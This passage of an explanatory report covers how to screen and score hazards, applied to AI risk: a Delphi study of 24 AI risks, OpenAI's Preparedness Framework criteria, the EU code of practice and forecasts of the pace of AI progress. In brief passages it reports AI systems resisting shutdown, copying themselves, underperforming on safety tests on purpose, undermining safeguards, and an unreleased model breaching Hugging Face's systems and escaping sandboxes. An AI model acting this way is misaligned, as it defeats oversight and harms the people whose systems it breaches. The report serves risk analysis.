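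With one rescue each, the five experts add at most five assessments. At a break-even probability of 2%, the rescues are worthwhile if more than one rescued hazard in 50 proves to be high. Some experts will use their rescue on a favourite subject, which the panel can discourage by asking for a written reason. Rescue does not help with a hazard that all five experts misunderstand.

A second panel can help with that if its members come from a different field. Suppose two panels with the same error rates screen the list independently and keep any hazard that either would keep. The hit rate rises to 96% and the false-alarm rate to 36%. The panels keep 42 hazards and discard 58. On average, 0.4 of the discarded hazards are high, or 0.7%, which is well below the break-even probability.

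At ten minutes per judgement, the second screen takes 83 expert hours, equivalent to about eight assessments, and the longer list adds another 16 assessments. The gain is 1.6 fewer misses, worth 80 assessments. This is a better use of time than assessing all the discarded hazards, but only if the two panels make different mistakes. If both discard the same two high hazards, the extra work achieves nothing. Using different people for the scoring also makes agreement between the screen and the scores slightly more convincing.

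### Ranking hazards in pairs

If more hazards fall near the cut than a panel has places for, it needs a low-effort way to choose among them. One option is paired comparison, in which an expert looks at two hazards and says which better fits a question, such as which is more likely to cause a disaster. The expert never has to give a number, which avoids the ambiguous scales that cause trouble in other methods.

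Ioannou and colleagues used the method to rank threats to infrastructure in the Øresund region, which spans the strait between Denmark and Sweden. In 2016, eight people experienced in assessing risks there compared nine natural hazards and, separately, ten operational hazards such as rail accidents and power cuts. For each pair, they judged which was more likely to occur in the next five years, which to cause a disaster, and which to cause a lesser emergency. They worked alone, and the questionnaire took about 45 minutes. Software then turned the choices into a score for each hazard and tested whether the answers could be random.

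Each of the eight people gave consistent answers. As a group, they agreed reasonably well about natural hazards, ranking high winds, snowstorms and power cuts caused by lightning near the top, and to some extent about which operational hazards were more likely to occur. But their views conflicted when they ranked operational hazards by disaster and emergency, and the combined rankings could not be distinguished from random ones. An ordinary average would have hidden this conflict, and an official might have trusted a ranking that meant very little.

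The group gave a pandemic the highest average score of any operational hazard for causing a disaster. Ioannou and colleagues write that COVID-19 vindicated this choice, but the evidence for that is thin because the disaster ranking as a whole was indistinguishable from chance. The group also judged a pandemic less likely to occur within five years than any other operational hazard except an aircraft hitting the bridge, and COVID-19 arrived within four. A screen based on likelihood alone would probably have discarded pandemics.

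Paired comparison is practical only for short lists. The number of pairs among n hazards is n × (n − 1) / 2, so ten hazards make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. At ten seconds a pair, comparing all 100 hazards on a single question would take each expert almost 14 hours. Ioannou and colleagues found that a maximum of 10 to 15 hazards per class was adequate.

The method suits the four spare places in the example. If the experts nominate 12 discarded hazards, each expert has 66 pairs to compare, which takes about 11 minutes. The comparisons only rank the hazards, so they can't show whether any of the 12 has a good enough chance of being high to justify an assessment. If the group's ranking is no better than random, drawing lots for the four places would work just as well.

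## How AI risks have been selected and scored so far

Existing ways of selecting and scoring AI risks include a Delphi study that scored a full set of risk categories, OpenAI's criteria for deciding which dangers to track, and an EU code of practice that names some risks and requires developers to look for others. A brief search found no published exercise that screens AI risks by their sensitivity to drivers of change, though one may well exist.

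### A Delphi study with 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do by September 2030. The core team works at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study.

The team recruited experts in four ways: a database of conference attendees and authors, nominations by existing participants, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. Each expert needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people invited through the database and nominations, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were from North America or Europe. Of the experts, 102 worked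 at universities and nine at companies that build the most advanced AI.

The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous comments, summaries of those comments, and charts of the group's answers. The form already contained their earlier answers, which saved time but may have discouraged them from changing their minds.

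Saeri and colleagues used the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository and did not screen any risks out. These categories cover most of the 1,725 risks the repository had collected from 74 frameworks. Grouping shortens the list, but each category covers about 70 entries on average. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, includes both a state's autonomous weapons and a lone attacker with an ordinary AI tool. Cheaper computing might change one of these risks much more than the other, and a single rating would hide the difference. The team accepted such broad categories because finer ones would have overburdened the experts.

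Some of the 24 categories are closer to drivers than to hazards. "Competitive dynamics" refers to developers or states racing to get ahead by releasing unsafe systems, which would raise many of the other risks. One expert called it "upstream" of many other categories, and another described multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, as a catalyst for other risks. To screen by driver sensitivity, a panel would have to separate these categories from the hazards they affect.

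Experts rated only the categories they knew. The number of experts per category ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Even the smallest group was far larger than CLEFSA's average of 2.8 assessments per issue, so each person's opinion had much less influence on the result.

### How the panel scored severity

Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. Saeri and colleagues described the levels for ten areas, including privacy and democratic norms. Two of the areas were physical harm and financial loss:

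| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

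Dividing points among the five levels lets an expert record a small chance of catastrophe, which the curve fitted to CLEFSA's scores could almost erase. But the mean can hide that chance. Suppose one expert gives 50 points each to levels 3 and 4, while another gives levels 1 to 5 10, 10, 25, 30 and 25 points respectively. Both have a mean of 3.5, but only the second expert sees a chance of catastrophe (level 5), at 25%. Saeri and colleagues therefore reported the probability of catastrophe as well as the mean.

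The experts gave their answers for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
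|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The dangerous capabilities category covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether they cause harm through misuse or by accident. It overlaps with the weapons and cyberattacks category, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong in either. The five means differ by only 0.05 and their intervals overlap, so the order within this group means little.

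The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a combined probability from these estimates, because they did not ask the panel for one and catastrophes are likely to be correlated. If 18 such risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

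### Two levels of mitigation but no stated pace

The mean severity of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points under pragmatic mitigations. These changes are deltas like CLEFSA's, but they measure the effect of mitigation instead of climate. The risks that stood out also changed. The chance of catastrophe fell to 7% for competitive dynamics but stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

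The estimated chance of catastrophe fell furthest, in percentage points, for the risks where it had been high. Saeri and colleagues could not tell whether the experts thought these risks were easier to reduce or whether the higher estimates just had more room to fall. The higher starting estimates are probably not the whole explanation, because the estimate for competitive dynamics fell by about 58% of its original value and the one for dangerous capabilities by only about 44%, though the margins of error are wide.

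Neither scenario specifies how fast AI will progress. The published methods do not mention a briefing on this, so the experts apparently had to make their own assumptions. Saeri and colleagues chose five years partly because it allows time for sudden jumps in capability. One expert expected AI systems to complete engineering tasks that take 40 to 80 hours by 2030. Another doubted that AI tools could yet form their own goals and did not expect companies to release any that could. The panel received a summary that included the first forecast, so some experts did read it, but only as a colleague's opinion.

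This makes the disagreements hard to interpret. Suppose two experts agree that a risk has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if AI advances fast and a 5% chance if it advances slowly. One thinks fast progress has a 20% chance of happening, and the other thinks it has an 80% chance:

first expert = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

second expert = 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%

The two experts give different answers only because they disagree about the driver, the pace of progress. Both believe that faster progress adds 25 percentage points to the risk. A third expert might answer 10%, the same as the first, but believe that the pace makes no difference. Driver sensitivity therefore can't be worked out from these answers. To measure it, the team would have had to describe a slow path and a fast one and ask for a separate answer on each.

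### Where the experts disagreed

On severity, the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. The disagreement was greatest for risks with no past events to go by, such as dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals). Cybercrime has a long record of losses, which gives experts at least a starting point.

The panel also judged who is exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. It rated users and the wider public as most vulnerable, and gave most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It considered information, finance and national security the most exposed economic sectors. Agreement was strongest at the extremes of the scale. For types of organisation and user, the panel reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only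 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

Saeri and colleagues regard the disagreement about vulnerability as mostly factual, so better evidence could settle it. They see the disagreement about responsibility as mostly one of values. One expert argued, for instance, that a regulator is no more responsible for AI scams than a judge is for crime. More data would not settle this kind of disagreement, and a Delphi round only reveals it.

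Experts in every field were also asked to choose up to three of the 24 risks as their main concerns, and their answers show how a quick screen might have performed. The five most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer agree on basic facts (21.6%), and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). If a panel had scored only these five, it would have kept three of the five risks with the highest mean severity and missed competitive dynamics and false information. Choosing five risks at random would have kept about one on average.

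This comparison is rough because different people answered the two questions and the severity scores near the top are very close. The gaps were larger further down the list. For example, overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have picked risks prominent in their minds, or cared about harms the severity scale does not fully capture.

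### Objections to the scores

Some comments from the study's own panel challenge its questions. One expert called the severity question "severely flawed" because ordinary economic change can reach its financial thresholds. If one million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the loss would be $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic even if society as a whole became richer.

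The $100 billion figure can also be read in more than one way. Some commenters put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years, and assert that AI-related scams already exceed it. Anyone who believes this should put the chance of catastrophe from scams close to 100%, while an expert who pictures a single disaster would put it much lower. The panel's averages may therefore combine estimates of everyday losses with estimates of rare disasters.

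Saeri and colleagues accept that the scale is imprecise. They originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial with six experts because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left no level covering damage between $10 billion and $100 billion. They also concede that an authoritarian takeover of the world, which they put at level 5, may be much worse than one million deaths. They argue that a single scale for 24 different risks cannot avoid such problems, and suggest a separate Delphi study to improve it.

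Another expert asked whether the harm from AI should be measured on its own or against what would happen without AI. The expert's example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, so fewer of them receive transplants. If the alternative is a blood test that those patients cannot afford, the formula may cause little extra harm. The paper's discussion of limitations does not cover this point, although it could change the score of any risk that existed before AI.

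The make-up of the panel may have raised the scores. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and each rated only the areas they had chosen to work in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, but they argue that comparing 24 technical areas requires specialist knowledge. They also report that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. This is loose agreement, since a platform's forecast could be 2% where the panel gave 20%.

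One expert also objected to the word "cost-effective" in the description of the second scenario, because nuclear engineers do not cut back on safety to save money. The team kept the description short to avoid steering the experts towards a particular budget or policy, and accepts that the experts probably imagined different measures.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary for a wider audience, draws three policy conclusions: stronger mitigations, enforceable rules and international coordination. These go further than the survey's findings. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts which measures would work or what they would cost, and they list this among the survey's limitations. The scores show which risks worry the panel most, but a risk that is slightly less severe and much easier to reduce might deserve attention first.

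### OpenAI's five criteria

Companies that build AI have to decide which dangers to test for before they release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company does this. It tracks an area of capability only if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible. OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable. OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
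3. Severe. There is a plausible account of how someone or something would cause severe harm.
4. Net new. Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost, or with those attackers, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

Three areas meet OpenAI's five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each area. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI therefore screens risks with the five criteria and uses the thresholds instead of scores for likelihood and impact.

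OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, this definition implies $100 million per death. Taken literally, at the Delphi panel's catastrophic level, one million deaths are equivalent to $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. A cyberattack that killed 5,000 people would count as severe harm for OpenAI but would fall far short of the panel's catastrophic level for physical harm.

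Two examples illustrate the criteria. OpenAI tracks the risk of AI helping a novice make a known biological weapon, but its list does not include AI that manipulates public opinion. How the criteria apply to manipulation is open to dispute.

| Criterion | Helping a novice make a biological weapon | Manipulating public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes. The AI supplies expertise that the novice lacks. | Yes. The AI can hold persuasive conversations with millions of people. |
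| Measurable | Largely. Testers can check the model's advice on laboratory work. | Partly. Testers can measure a change in one person's opinion, but not the effect on a country. |
| Severe | Yes. An outbreak could kill thousands. | Possibly, for instance if propaganda led to mass violence. |
| Net new | Yes. Novices could not do this with the tools of 2021. | Doubtful. Governments already ran large propaganda campaigns. |
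| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes. Nobody can reverse the deaths. | Usually not. Opinions change slowly and can change back. |

A risk passes this screen only if assessors judge that it meets all five criteria. The resulting short list is easy to defend, but one mistaken judgement can exclude a serious risk. If a risk does meet all five criteria, and assessors judge each one correctly 90% of the time with independent errors, it has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing.

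The second criterion depends on the state of research as well as on the danger. OpenAI does not include autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself, resists shutdown and gains resources, among its tracked categories, because it considers its account of the threat too immature. New dangers will often fail the criterion for this reason.

OpenAI keeps some of the risks left off its main list on a second list, which it calls Research Categories. These include autonomous replication, nuclear and radiological capabilities, long sequences of actions without human direction, deliberate underperformance on safety tests, and the undermining of safeguards. OpenAI reviews these risks periodically and may promote them to the main list, so it has given them lower priority rather than removed them.

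OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of the framework, but the current version puts it on neither list, so it has no such route back to being tracked. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risk areas. Fortune (2025) reported that other specialists welcomed the clearer risk categories and the greater attention to emerging threats such as autonomous replication. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents the changes as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

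The criteria would also exclude some of the Delphi panel's most persistent risks. Environmental harm and unemployment build up gradually, and tests of a model's capabilities can hardly measure them. Power centralisation might count as irremediable, since one expert described it as self-reinforcing and difficult to reverse, but it would probably also be excluded as unmeasurable. OpenAI could reasonably answer that testing one company's models is the wrong way to deal with unemployment, but a government that copied the five criteria for a national risk register could not give the same answer.

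### Which version is in force

OpenAI last published a revision of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). One of its unreleased models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the rewrite to a new model, Astra, which was close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

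The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework still appears to apply. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, used that version's thresholds to rate Astra as the company's first Critical model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI gave another model the same rating under the framework on 5 November. No replacement seems to have appeared by then.

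### The EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, combines a fixed list of risks with an open search for others. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, which are large-scale risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread through the many products built on them.

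Four risks are always included: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer doesn't need to show that its model poses one of these before assessing it. To find other systemic risks, the developer follows three steps:

1. List risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developer draws on general research, on what it knows about this model and similar ones, including incidents and near misses, and on information from the authorities.
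2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk. Relevant features include how fast the harm would spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities.
3. Decide which of the listed risks are systemic.

The developer then writes scenarios for every systemic risk it has identified and uses them in the full assessment.

One of the features in the second step, whether a risk grows with capability, comes close to driver sensitivity because capability is a driver. But like CLEFSA's test for relevance to climate, it only covers whether a link exists, and most risks from a general-purpose model would pass. The code does not require developers to estimate how much a risk would grow if capability rose by a stated amount.

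OpenAI's documents show that the choice of screen affects which risks a company lists. OpenAI (2026) announced a separate framework to explain how its practices fit the EU code and a Californian law, while the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation, which the company's own criteria had left out. OpenAI therefore has two different lists of dangers, mainly because they came from different sets of rules.

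### What faster AI progress would change

Suppose AI progress sped up sharply. The three approaches would respond in different ways.

| Approach | What could add a risk | What could drop a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | A new taxonomy and a new survey | A new taxonomy; low scores remove nothing |
| OpenAI's criteria | Evidence that the risk now meets all five | A failure to meet any one, for instance because people can now remedy the harm |
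| EU code | A developer's finding that the risk is systemic | A new finding for risks the developer added; a revision of the code for the four named risks |

For example, large groups of AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) might cause a financial crash by reacting to one another. The Delphi study already has a category for multi-agent risks, but its scores date from autumn 2025, and faster AI progress would affect them only if the team repeated the survey. Saeri and colleagues do suggest, though, tracking how expert judgement changes as capabilities grow.

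OpenAI's lists do not name this danger directly. Faster progress could make it more plausible and more severe, but OpenAI's criterion of measurability would also require a test that closely tracked it. Tests take time to build, so a new category could be delayed just when the danger was growing fastest. Under the EU code, a near miss involving a similar model could be enough to put the risk on a developer's initial list, but the developer would then judge whether it went any further.

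Faster progress could also reduce some risks. If AI found and repaired software flaws before criminals could use them, cyberattacks might no longer cause severe harm, and OpenAI could drop the category. Cheaper AI tools alone would not make a tracked risk fail the "net new" criterion, because OpenAI judges what is new against the tools available in about 2021. Cyberattacks would stay on the EU code's list until someone revised the code, even if the danger had become small.

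Rapid progress has so far affected OpenAI's ratings more than its list. Cybersecurity was already a tracked category when Astra reached the Critical threshold, so the company had to strengthen its safeguards but did not need a new category. The Hugging Face breach fits this pattern less clearly. Hacking belongs to a tracked category, but The Free Press Journal describes the breach as one of several incidents in which AI companies' models got past safeguards and sandboxes, the closed environments used for testing. OpenAI had placed the undermining of safeguards on its second list, among the dangers that did not yet meet its criteria.

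## How uncertain the drivers of AI progress are, and how soon a screen expires

A panel that screens AI risks by driver sensitivity has to say how far each driver will move. Saeri and colleagues left their experts to make their own assumptions about this. Researchers disagree widely, with estimates of the yearly gain in one driver, algorithmic efficiency, ranging from none to 60-fold. The pace of change also determines how long a screen stays valid, because a hazard that needs more capable AI than exists today may become serious a few months after a panel discards it.

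### What researchers can measure

Most of the figures in this table come from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which collects the available estimates of what drives AI progress.

| Driver | What researchers measure | Estimates | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Computing used to train leading models; total stock of AI chips | 4- to 5-fold growth a year since 2010; 3.3-fold a year | Few data on training since 2024 |
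| Algorithmic efficiency | Fall in the computing that a given capability requires | 1- to 60-fold a year | The share that comes from better data |
| Research staff | Headcount at leading companies | 2- to 3-fold growth a year | How many of the staff do research |
| Data | Companies' spending on data | Almost none | Nearly everything |
| Spending | Companies' revenue | About 3-fold growth a year | Research spending over time |
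| AI's help with AI research | Researchers' own reports of their productivity | 1.4- to 4-fold | The effect of each further gain in capability |
| Deployment | Executives' reports of effects on their firms | Nine in ten see none so far | How output will respond to better AI |
| Power, chips, regulation, pauses | No common measure | None | Size and timing |

Computing power has the best record, but final training runs use only a small part of it. One estimate for 2024 puts them at 10% of OpenAI's research computing, with experiments taking the other 90%. Revenue is also an incomplete guide to AI companies' spending, because outside investors pay for much of it. If those investors lost confidence, progress could slow even while revenue grew.

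How widely AI is deployed matters for some hazards and hardly at all for others. A cyberattack may need only one attacker with one capable system, but mass unemployment would require much wider use of AI than today's. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

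The limits on AI progress are the hardest to put into a scenario. Cunningham and colleagues expect that a shortage of power or capital could slow the growth of computing, and that politics and regulation could slow deployment. Companies also sometimes pause voluntarily. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, but it is hard to say how much one company's pause slows the whole field.

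### Six-fold or sixty-fold

Algorithmic efficiency rises when a company can train an equally capable model with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain by placing 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They assumed that:

capability = k × ln(computing) + b

Here k is the capability that extra computing adds, and b captures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from families of models that a company had trained in the same way, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. With k at 0.168, the yearly gain in efficiency is:

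e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k appears in an exponent, a small error in it changes the answer a lot. Only three model families had enough data, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. LLaMA 2 gave a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold gain a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gave a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

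The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the computing needed to reach an existing level of capability falls, which is a slightly different question. It calculates a rate for each level from the 2023 to 2025 models that reached it with less computing than any earlier model. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average using the author's own weights was 60-fold. For the following year, the author expected about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

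Many other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of about 3- or 4-fold a year. Their agreement offers limited reassurance, because relaxing some of the usual statistical assumptions could change an estimate almost tenfold, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress* from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI also thinks that better data may account for most of the gain. If so, a shortage of good data would slow "algorithmic" progress too, and a panel should not treat data and algorithms as separate drivers.

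The right figure also depends on the hazard. Suppose training today's best model takes $100 million of computing, and the danger is that a small group with $100,000 could train its equal. If the price of computing stays the same, that requires a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency, which would take 3.9 years at 6-fold a year and 1.7 years at 60-fold. MIRI's catch-up rate is the relevant kind of estimate for this danger. It is a poor guide to dangers that come only from the most advanced models, because it measures how fast others reach levels the leaders have already passed.

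### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI's own contribution to AI progress is the driver most likely to change the pace of the others. The evidence for that contribution is mostly self-reported. Technical workers in one survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model puts the figure at roughly four times. Cunningham and colleagues find the upward trend clear but the size of the effect hard to interpret.

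Use of AI agents has grown. A chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median researcher's daily spending on them rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. But this spending doesn't show how much faster research is progressing. The research non-profit METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, after volunteers had already made that training 33 times faster. With a budget of up to $10,000, the models made only small contributions, as The Decoder reported in *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

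What matters most for a forecast is whether better AI speeds up research enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a loop, which they calibrate with rough figures:

1. Research effort that is 1% higher eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, since both have roughly tripled each year.
2. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient add about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
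3. Each extra point raises the productivity of AI research by some percentage, and this is the number nobody knows well.

The loop sustains itself only if the last step returns at least the 1% of extra effort that went in, which requires about 15% per point (0.065 × 15% ≈ 1%). The best estimate since coding agents arrived is about 9%, so each 1% of extra effort returns only about 0.6%. By this calculation, AI progress still depends on more people and chips.

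The conclusion is fragile. If efficiency has grown 10-fold a year, as one estimate in the survey suggests, the first step gives 2.1% instead of 1%, and the loop returns 1.2% even at 9% per point. That result is also open to doubt, because research effort has probably grown faster than 3-fold recently, and estimates of fast efficiency growth often come with a lower estimate of what each gain adds to capability. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a summary by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

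An acceleration could also stop early. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing for that part to zero, the total would fall only by half. A panel might therefore see the pace double for a year and then return to what it was.

### From drivers to capability trends

Computing and algorithms are drivers, and they produce a capability trend in which AI can complete increasingly long tasks. METR measures this trend with a "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

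On the scale Ho and colleagues use, leading models gained about 0.55 points a year, about 0.30 from better algorithms and the rest from extra computing. They also found that METR's time horizon grows exponentially with the score, and a gain of 0.55 points a year corresponds to the horizon doubling about every four months. If training computing stopped growing, perhaps because of a chip shortage, the gain would fall to 0.30 points a year and the doubling time would rise to about seven and a half months. Their range for the algorithmic part is 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the doubling time could be anywhere from four and a half months to almost two years. It could be even longer, because researchers have relied on ever more computing to find better algorithms.

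A panel can avoid some of this uncertainty by extrapolating the trend directly, but the answer then depends on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for models since 2019. Over two years, the first implies growth of about 300-fold and the second about 13-fold. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes, which would grow to about 1,600 hours (40 working weeks) at the faster rate and about 70 hours (nearly two working weeks) at the slower one. EFSA could use a single climate scenario because emissions paths hardly diverge before 2045, but the two AI projections differ more than twentyfold after two years.

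Neither fit is safe to use alone. The faster one uses recent models, which is an advantage if the pace has really changed, but it rests on few of them. METR's previous set of tasks gave 109 days for the same period. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. But in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee says her forecasts for the end of 2026 seemed much too conservative a month after she made them.

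In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons, lowering the estimates by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Even a 20% drop is small compared with the growth in time horizons. It is about a third of a doubling, which takes about a month if time horizons double every 89 days.

The choice of tasks matters more and can often double or halve a result. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about seven. None of the roughly 230 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest.

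The newest models are the hardest to measure because they succeed at nearly everything in the test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded set of tasks as "now nearly saturated". METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the time-horizon method's main authors, adds that many people overstate the method's precision and that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI system can work alone.

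### How long a screen stays valid

Suppose a panel discards a hazard because an attack would require AI that can complete four-hour tasks, and the best system manages only one hour. The screen is valid for this hazard until the trend reaches four hours. If the level today is L₀ and it doubles every D days, the level after t days is:

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/D)

Setting this equal to L*, the level at which the hazard would pass the screen, gives:

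t = D × log₂(L* / L₀)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings that remain. A fourfold rise is two doublings, so it takes 178 days at the faster pace and 392 days at the slower one. The middle column uses METR's fit for models since 2023.

| Rise needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 89 days | 131 days | 196 days |
| 4-fold | 178 days | 262 days | 392 days |
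| 16-fold | 356 days | 524 days | 784 days |

Even a hazard that looks far beyond current AI does not stay that way for long. If a hazard would matter only once AI became 16 times better, the panel has about a year before then at the faster pace and just over two years at the slower one.

The panel also has to guess the level at which the hazard becomes serious. If that guess is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time. If the panel estimates that a fourfold rise is needed, but the true figure could be twofold or eightfold, the rise could take as little as 89 days at the faster pace or as much as 588 days at the slower one. Good experts can narrow the estimate of the required rise by describing what an attacker would need, but they cannot do much to reduce the uncertainty about the doubling time.

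Part of a screen's valid period passes before anyone can use the results. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) say in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. If a panel starts with current measurements and takes 105 days, a screen that is valid for 178 days has 73 days left when it is published. The measurements may already be old when the panel starts. METR warns on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may take some time to measure a new model or may not measure it at all.

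The formula applies only to hazards that depend on a trend reaching some level. The worker who poisons a town's water by hand never passes the screen, however fast AI improves. The decision to discard breaking encryption by trying every key does expire, but the date depends on a different trend, the growth of the thieves' computing power. The thieves in that example needed more than ten times their present computing power. If it doubled every seven months, as the world's stock of AI chips does, it would grow tenfold in about 23 months. A panel should therefore record which trend each discarded hazard depends on, and the level at which the panel would reconsider that hazard.

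A doubling time can change within months. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and that two newer models then substantially exceeded both trends.

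A panel that discarded a cyber hazard in November 2025 because it needed a fourfold rise would have expected the screen to last 16 months, until March 2027. The February estimate shortens that to 9.4 months, until around late August 2026. The two newer models would have made the date earlier still, though AISI could not tell whether they were part of a new, faster trend. The longest task in AISI's test takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, so the test has much the same ceiling problem as METR's.

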